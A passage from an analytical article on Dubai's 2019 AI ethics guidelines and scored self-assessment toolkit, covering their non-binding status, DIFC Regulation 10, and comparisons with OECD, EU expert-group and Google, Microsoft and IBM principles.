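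The UAE government describes its guidelines as "non-binding" and "non-mandatory". They extend Dubai's advice to the whole country but have no more legal force. They cover only systems that make or inform significant decisions, including critical ones, so their scope is in that respect narrower than that of Dubai's questionnaire. The federal advice on appeals against non-significant decisions may therefore be left over from the Dubai text.

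Lawyers have continued to treat both texts as guidance. In the UAE chapter of Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2024* (2024), the law firm Bird & Bird found no specific AI law in the country and no enforcement relating to AI, and expected official guidance such as Smart Dubai's to shape later regulation. Latham & Watkins' *AI in the UAE* (2025) lists Digital Dubai's principles with the federal guidelines, which it describes as non-binding. The firm adds that a UAE policy on the country's international stance on AI makes adherence to such standards "a priority of enforcement", but does not explain how anyone would enforce a non-binding text.

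### Regulation 10 in the financial centre

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) is a free zone with its own data protection law. Its Regulation 10, in force since September 2023, is binding and covers autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that process personal data. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, has the full text under the title *DIFC Data Protection Regulations, Regulation 10* (2023).

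A lender in the zone whose website uses such a system must give users a notice when they first use it. The notice must describe what the system does with personal data, what it produces, its safeguards and the "codes, certifications or principles" behind its design. These "may include" those of the Dubai Digital Authority (Digital Dubai's formal name), the OECD, UNESCO, the US standards institute NIST and the UAE's financial regulators, among others. A lender can therefore design its system to NIST's framework and never mention Dubai's. The regulation does not name the 2019 documents, though they are the obvious ones for a lender to cite.

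A lender that cites the guidelines takes on some legal risk. Taha (2026), in *AI Regulation In The DIFC*, a commentary from the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that misstatements about adherence to principles may trigger investigation and enforcement. A lender that claimed to follow Dubai's guidelines but gave refused applicants no way to appeal could face both, because the guidelines use the word "should" for appeals against significant decisions. It would be harder to prove a misstatement by a lender that gave no reasons for its refusals, because the guidelines recommend only that it consider giving reasons, and it could say that it had considered this.

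The regulation has stricter requirements. A system's processing of personal data must be explainable in non-technical terms, "with appropriate supporting evidence". The system must also be ethical, fair, secure and accountable. Although these requirements resemble the Dubai AI Principles, Taha traces the regulation's concepts to OECD guidelines and to British and European data protection rules.

A self-assessed score is also not enough for the riskiest uses. The regulation bans commercial systems from high-risk processing unless the zone's data protection commissioner has set audit and certification requirements and the system meets them. The operator or the organisation deploying the system must also appoint an officer to oversee it. Pinsent Masons reported in 2026 that an accreditation and certification framework now supplements the regulation. Noqta's *DIFC Regulation 10 AI Compliance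 Dubai 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post and so a weaker source, gives 1 January 2026 as the compliance deadline and says enforcement has begun.

In June 2026, the DIFC proposed replacing the word "principles" in the rule on notices with the broader "policy frameworks" and adding safety to the design requirements (Hadef & Partners, *AI and Data Privacy*, 2026). A new Regulation 11 would let the commissioner recognise outside certification schemes. Dubai's principles would presumably still be acceptable in a notice, but a questionnaire score seems unlikely to count as certification, since nobody checks it. The consultation closed on 18 July, and by early December there was no sign that the DIFC had adopted the changes.

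### Rules for government bodies and their suppliers

Digital Dubai and the Dubai Future Foundation launched an AI Policy for Government Entities in April 2025. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews first edition of Dubai State of AI Report* (2025), the policy sets a single governance framework for AI in all the city's government departments. Its principles are explainability, human-centricity, interoperability and proactive regulation. Only explainability is also one of the four headings in the AI Ethics Guidelines. The announcement does not mention the 2019 toolkit, a minimum score or any penalty for departments that fall short.

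The policy probably has more force inside government than the toolkit did, because it covers every department, not only those that choose to adopt it. In April 2026 Digital Dubai began a training programme with a track for departments' chief AI officers on implementing the policy, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai launches AI to build an AI ready government workforce*. The policy does not cover private firms unless they work for the government.

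The Dubai Health Authority and the Roads and Transport Authority, two early users of the toolkit, now also apply binding rules in their own fields. Latham & Watkins report that the health authority requires independent validation and risk assessment of AI systems in healthcare. A 2023 Dubai law requires autonomous vehicles to have a licence from the transport authority before using the emirate's roads. The transport authority can also inspect vehicles and set safety standards.

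An outside body also checks companies that sell AI to the government. In October 2025 the city's finance department called on government bodies to use suppliers with the Dubai AI Seal and described the certification as a requirement, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Finance calls on government entities to contract AI certified suppliers*. The seal applies to companies, while the 2019 questionnaire applies to individual systems, so a certified supplier could still sell a department a system that would score poorly.

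## How the Dubai texts compare with OECD, EU and corporate documents

Smart Dubai could borrow from the AI principles of Google, Microsoft and IBM, which were published before it launched its toolkit, and it consulted all three companies. The *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), from the European High-Level Expert Group on AI, came out three weeks before the launch, which left Smart Dubai little time to absorb them. The final European text followed in April 2019 and the OECD's principles in May. The experts preparing the OECD's principles were still working when the toolkit launched, and held their last meeting in Dubai a month later.

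The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its principles in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It has five principles for "AI actors", meaning those who develop, deploy or operate AI, and five recommendations for governments. The European Commission appointed the European group's 52 experts. The group received more than 500 comments on its draft, according to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The final text starts with four ethical principles, then sets out seven requirements and a list of questions for organisations.

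The corporate texts are much shorter. Google published seven objectives in June 2018 and listed four kinds of AI application it would not pursue. Microsoft named six principles that year: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. IBM published three *Principles for Trust and Transparency* and a separate guide for designers, *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*.

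| | Dubai | OECD | EU expert group | Google, Microsoft and IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | City agency, January 2019 | Intergovernmental body, May 2019 | Commission-appointed experts, April 2019 | The companies, 2018 |
| Addressees | Government bodies, firms, interested individuals | AI actors and governments | Everyone who develops, deploys, uses or is affected by AI | Mainly their own staff; IBM's guide is for designers generally |
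| Legal force | None | Not binding, but a political commitment by governments | None | None; company policy |
| Fairness | Representative data, bias tests, a documented definition of fairness | Non-discrimination, equality, social justice | Avoiding unfair bias, accessibility, consulting those affected | Avoiding or reducing unfair bias |
| Accountability | Appeals against significant decisions, external audit of critical ones | Actors answer for their systems according to their role | Auditability, impact assessment, redress | Google: "appropriate" opportunities for appeal; Microsoft and IBM: people answer for the systems they build |
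| Transparency and explanation | Telling people about significant decisions; considering giving reasons | Telling people they are dealing with AI; giving reasons they can use in a challenge | Traceability, explanation, disclosure that a system is AI | Understandable systems, relevant explanations |
| Safety and human control | Two short statements | Robustness and risk management; capacity for human determination | Fallback plans, resilience to attack, several levels of human oversight | Google and Microsoft: safety testing; IBM: AI should augment human intelligence |
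| Privacy | One short statement | Listed among the values to respect and the risks to manage | A full requirement, with data governance | Google: notice and consent; Microsoft: privacy and security; IBM: clients own their data |
| Means of checking | Self-assessment with a percentage score | OECD committee monitors governments' implementation | Self-assessment questions, no score in 2019 | Internal review |

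The Dubai entries on fairness, accountability and transparency rely on the wording of the 2022 federal guidelines.

### Appeals, opt-outs and reasons

Dubai goes further than the OECD on appeals, but not on giving reasons for decisions. Under the OECD principles, anyone adversely affected by an AI system should get plain information about the factors and logic behind the outcome, so that they can challenge it. The OECD did not ask for an appeals procedure or an opt-out like Dubai's. Its closest provision to an opt-out is "capacity for human determination", which it gives as an example of a safeguard.

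A bank that followed only the OECD principles would tell the woman why it refused her a loan, but it might have no office to handle her complaint. If it followed only Dubai's "should" guidelines, it could have such an office but not explain the refusal.

The OECD's duty to inform also covers more decisions, since it isn't limited to significant ones. But the information only has to be "appropriate to the context" and consistent with the state of the art, so a bank with an opaque model has much the same excuse as it does under Dubai's reference to "the choice of model".

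The European text's principle of fairness includes being able to contest a decision and seek effective redress, and the text also calls for people to have the option of dealing with a human where their fundamental rights require it. So Dubai's advice on appeals was fairly strong for 2019, but not unique. The Dubai guidelines were more distinctive in varying the duties with the type of decision.

### Rights as a foundation

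The European guidelines draw much more on fundamental rights than Dubai's do. The expert group derived its four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) from rights in the EU treaties, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law. The Dubai AI Principles call for AI that promotes "human values, freedom, and dignity", but the version Song lists doesn't refer to any law or treaty that defines those terms.

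Basing principles on rights affects how an organisation should handle conflicts between them. The expert group accepted that trade-offs would arise, for example between accuracy and explainability, and asked organisations to document how they resolved them. But it treated some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, and said that an organisation should not go ahead with a system in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Dubai's score, by contrast, allows a good mark on one guideline to make up for a bad mark on another, although the red alerts limit this.

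A foundation in rights is less help with the harder questions of fairness. A right to non-discrimination does not settle whether a bank with applicants from two districts should approve both groups at the same rate or give equal treatment to people who are equally likely to repay. Developers can at least follow Dubai's advice to choose a definition of fairness and record their reasons.

The European guidelines were also advisory and gave no one any rights. According to the Commission's summary, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, but the expert group dealt mainly with ethics and robustness and left lawfulness to existing law. A refused applicant in Paris was better protected than one in Dubai because she could rely on the EU's data protection law.

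### A list of questions and a score

The last chapter of the European guidelines is an assessment list for developers and deployers of AI systems, and the Commission planned to pilot the list from the summer of 2019, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). The list's questions include whether the organisation assessed the effect on fundamental rights and whether it provided a way to stop the system safely. The 2019 list had no points, weights or pass mark.

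Both texts rely on organisations to assess themselves honestly, but the European list is broader. It has questions on all seven requirements, including human oversight, robustness to attack, privacy and the environment, while Dubai's questionnaire covers only the four Ethics headings. A hospital system that leaked patients' records could do well in Dubai's assessment. Under the European list, the hospital would at least have to answer questions about data protection.

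Dubai's tool has some practical advantages. It sorts systems by the decisions they make, so a team building a leak detector can skip much of the advice meant for courts and banks. The European group told organisations to adapt its list to their own circumstances but left them to work out how. Dubai's tool also has a recommended minimum score, and a manager may respond more readily to a score of 48% than to several pages of answers.

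A single number also makes it easy to compare systems. Smart Dubai planned to use the data it collected to improve the tool, possibly by adding "benchmarking or relative scoring". Benchmarking could show a department that its appeals process was worse than average, but it would also give departments a stronger reason to rate themselves generously.

The expert group published the final Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in July 2020, after a pilot with more than 350 participants. The group also turned the list into a web-based tool that organisations could use to assess themselves and "receive guidance for improvement", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Commission welcomes final Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The tool is somewhat closer to Dubai's approach, but it shows a separate result for each of the seven requirements, so a strong result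 in transparency doesn't hide a weak one in privacy.

### What outsiders could check at the companies

The principles of Google, Microsoft and IBM gave outsiders no way to check whether the companies followed them. Google promised systems with "appropriate" opportunities for feedback, explanation and appeal, but it decided what was appropriate and its own staff reviewed its projects. Microsoft had an internal ethics committee, Aether. In 2018 IBM released AI Fairness 360, free software for detecting bias in models. A bank could use the software to test its own lending model, but releasing it did not open IBM's products to inspection.

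In March 2019, the month Dubai's advisory board first met, Google announced an external advisory council on AI ethics. Dubai's board outlasted the council, which Google dissolved about a week later, after employees and others objected to some of the members.

The part of the corporate texts that was easiest to check was Google's list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and technologies likely to cause overall harm. Google wrote its principles after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Journalists and staff could notice if Google signed a contract to build a weapon, but would struggle to show that it had failed to be "accountable to people". Dubai's closest equivalent, its statement on autonomous harm and deception, does not name a type of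 product or contract to avoid.

Dubai's guidelines are more demanding than the corporate principles in several places, notably on external audit and appeals, so although companies may have influenced the text through the consultation, they did not limit it to their own principles. IBM's guide for designers may be the most similar corporate text, because it also combines short principles with examples and questions for a team to discuss.

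Employees of Google and IBM also sat on the expert group that wrote the European guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that the group had only four ethicists and that the final text left out the "red lines" he had worked on, uses of AI that Europe should rule out. The final guidelines call such uses "critical concerns".

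### Planning for more intelligent systems

Dubai's call to plan for a future of "increasingly intelligent" systems was unusual for a government in early 2019. The OECD, Google, Microsoft and IBM principles have no equivalent. The 2016 US government report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little influence on current policy.

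The idea was already familiar among AI researchers. The Asilomar AI Principles, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in 2017, advised planning for risks from advanced AI in proportion to their expected impact. OpenAI's charter of April 2018 is largely about highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Dubai's principles share several other themes with Asilomar's, including human control, human values and shared benefits, so Smart Dubai may have used Asilomar as one of its benchmarks.

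The European experts' draft included a section on longer-term concerns, such as artificial consciousness and self-improving general AI, and acknowledged that the section was controversial within the group. The final version still recommends regular assessment of long-term concerns, but a footnote adds that many people consider examples such as superintelligence unrealistic. This position is more cautious than Dubai's. It is also more specific about what to do, since an organisation can carry out a regular assessment, although neither text assigns the work to anyone.

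The Beijing AI Principles, which research institutes and companies in the city published in May 2019, are a closer match to the Dubai texts. They encourage continuous research on the risks of general AI and superintelligence.

### How typical the Dubai text was

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020), a survey for Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compared 36 prominent documents, including Dubai's text and the OECD, European and corporate ones. It identified 47 individual principles and grouped them into eight themes. The table shows how many of the documents touched on each theme and where the theme appears in Dubai's toolkit.

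| Theme | Share of the 36 documents | Place in Dubai's toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 100% | Detailed guidelines |
| Privacy | 97% | One statement under Inclusiveness |
| Accountability | 97% | Detailed guidelines |
| Transparency and explainability | 94% | Detailed guidelines |
| Safety and security | 81% | Statements under Security |
| Professional responsibility | 78% | Scattered advice, such as consulting experts |
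| Human control of technology | 69% | One statement under Security, and advice on human review |
| Promotion of human values | 69% | Statements under Humanity and Inclusiveness |

The last column is based on a reading of the Dubai texts, not on the survey's coding. On that reading, the toolkit's subjects are typical, and it is slightly broader than most documents because it touches on all eight subjects. It is least typical in that it has little on privacy, which is as common in the survey as accountability.

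A larger survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (2019), gives a similar picture. It found 84 documents, 88% of them published after 2016, and Smart Dubai's was the only one from the UAE. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. Privacy was much less common than in the Harvard survey, probably because the two teams chose and coded their documents differently. Dignity, which Dubai's principles mention, appeared in only 13 documents, and sustainability, which is not among Dubai's twelve statements, appeared in only 14.

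Jobin and colleagues also found that proposals to use audits for transparency came mainly from data protection offices and non-profit organisations, while companies tended to suggest technical solutions. Smart Dubai was promoting AI and was neither a data protection office nor a non-profit, so its recommendation of external audits for critical decisions is one of the less typical parts of its text.

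Both surveys record which subjects a document covers, but they are less useful for judging how demanding it is. A one-line promise to be fair and several pages of advice on training data both count as fairness. Jobin and colleagues found that documents naming the same principles differed widely on what those principles meant and how to implement them.

### Was Dubai the first city?

At the launch, Smart Dubai called its questionnaire the "world's first city-government endorsed AI Ethics Self-Assessment Tool". Two months later, Cities Today made the broader claim that Dubai was "the first city to set out such a voluntary approach".

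The surveys offer some support, since none of the other 83 documents that Jobin and colleagues found came from a city government. The Montréal Declaration came from the Université de Montréal. But they searched for ethical principles and guidelines, so they could easily have missed a practical tool or a city's general declaration on technology.

In September 2018, San Francisco's city data office and partners including Johns Hopkins University's Center for Government Excellence released the *Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit*. It takes local officials through questions about an algorithm's risks, such as its bias and its effect on people, and suggests ways to manage them. In November, Amsterdam, Barcelona and New York founded the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights. Its declaration says that people should have understandable information about the AI systems that affect their lives and be able to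 question unfair ones. New York had also passed a law early that year to set up a task force on the city's use of automated decision systems.

Dubai was not the first city to offer a voluntary tool for thinking through the ethics of an algorithm, so the claim is wrong unless "such" is read narrowly. The narrow reading is defensible, because San Francisco's toolkit was a joint project that rated risk, while Dubai's was an official city product that gave a score for ethics and was open to private firms. Dubai may well have been the first city to combine principles, detailed guidelines and a scored questionnaire in one package.

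### What became of the other texts

In June 2019, G20 leaders welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's, according to the OECD. The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the whole text in May 2024, presenting the 2024 revision as a response to general-purpose and generative AI. The revision addressed misinformation and added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. It also qualified the advice on explanations, so that AI actors should give the factors and logic behind an outcome "where feasible and useful", which leaves the OECD's advice on giving reasons still stronger than Dubai's, but by less than before.

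The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, refers to the expert group's seven requirements in its preamble and turns several of them, such as human oversight, record-keeping and accuracy, into binding duties for high-risk systems. These systems include software that assesses people's creditworthiness. If a decision based on such a system significantly affects someone, the act entitles that person to an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. Dubai's guidelines only recommend that a bank consider providing such an explanation. A Dubai company may have to comply with the act if it sells its system in the EU or people there use the output.

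The EU's AI Act applies in stages. Its bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the remaining rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main high-risk requirements. They would then apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and by August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

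Microsoft turned its six principles into a detailed internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, and published a version of it in 2022. Since 2024 it has also issued yearly reports on how it applies the principles. These give outsiders more information, though Microsoft chooses what to include. IBM kept its three principles and in 2020 stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition software.

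Google rewrote its AI principles in February 2025 and removed the list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons. It now promises human oversight and consistency with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". An outsider would find it harder to show that Google had broken this promise than to show that it had built a weapon, which the earlier version ruled out.
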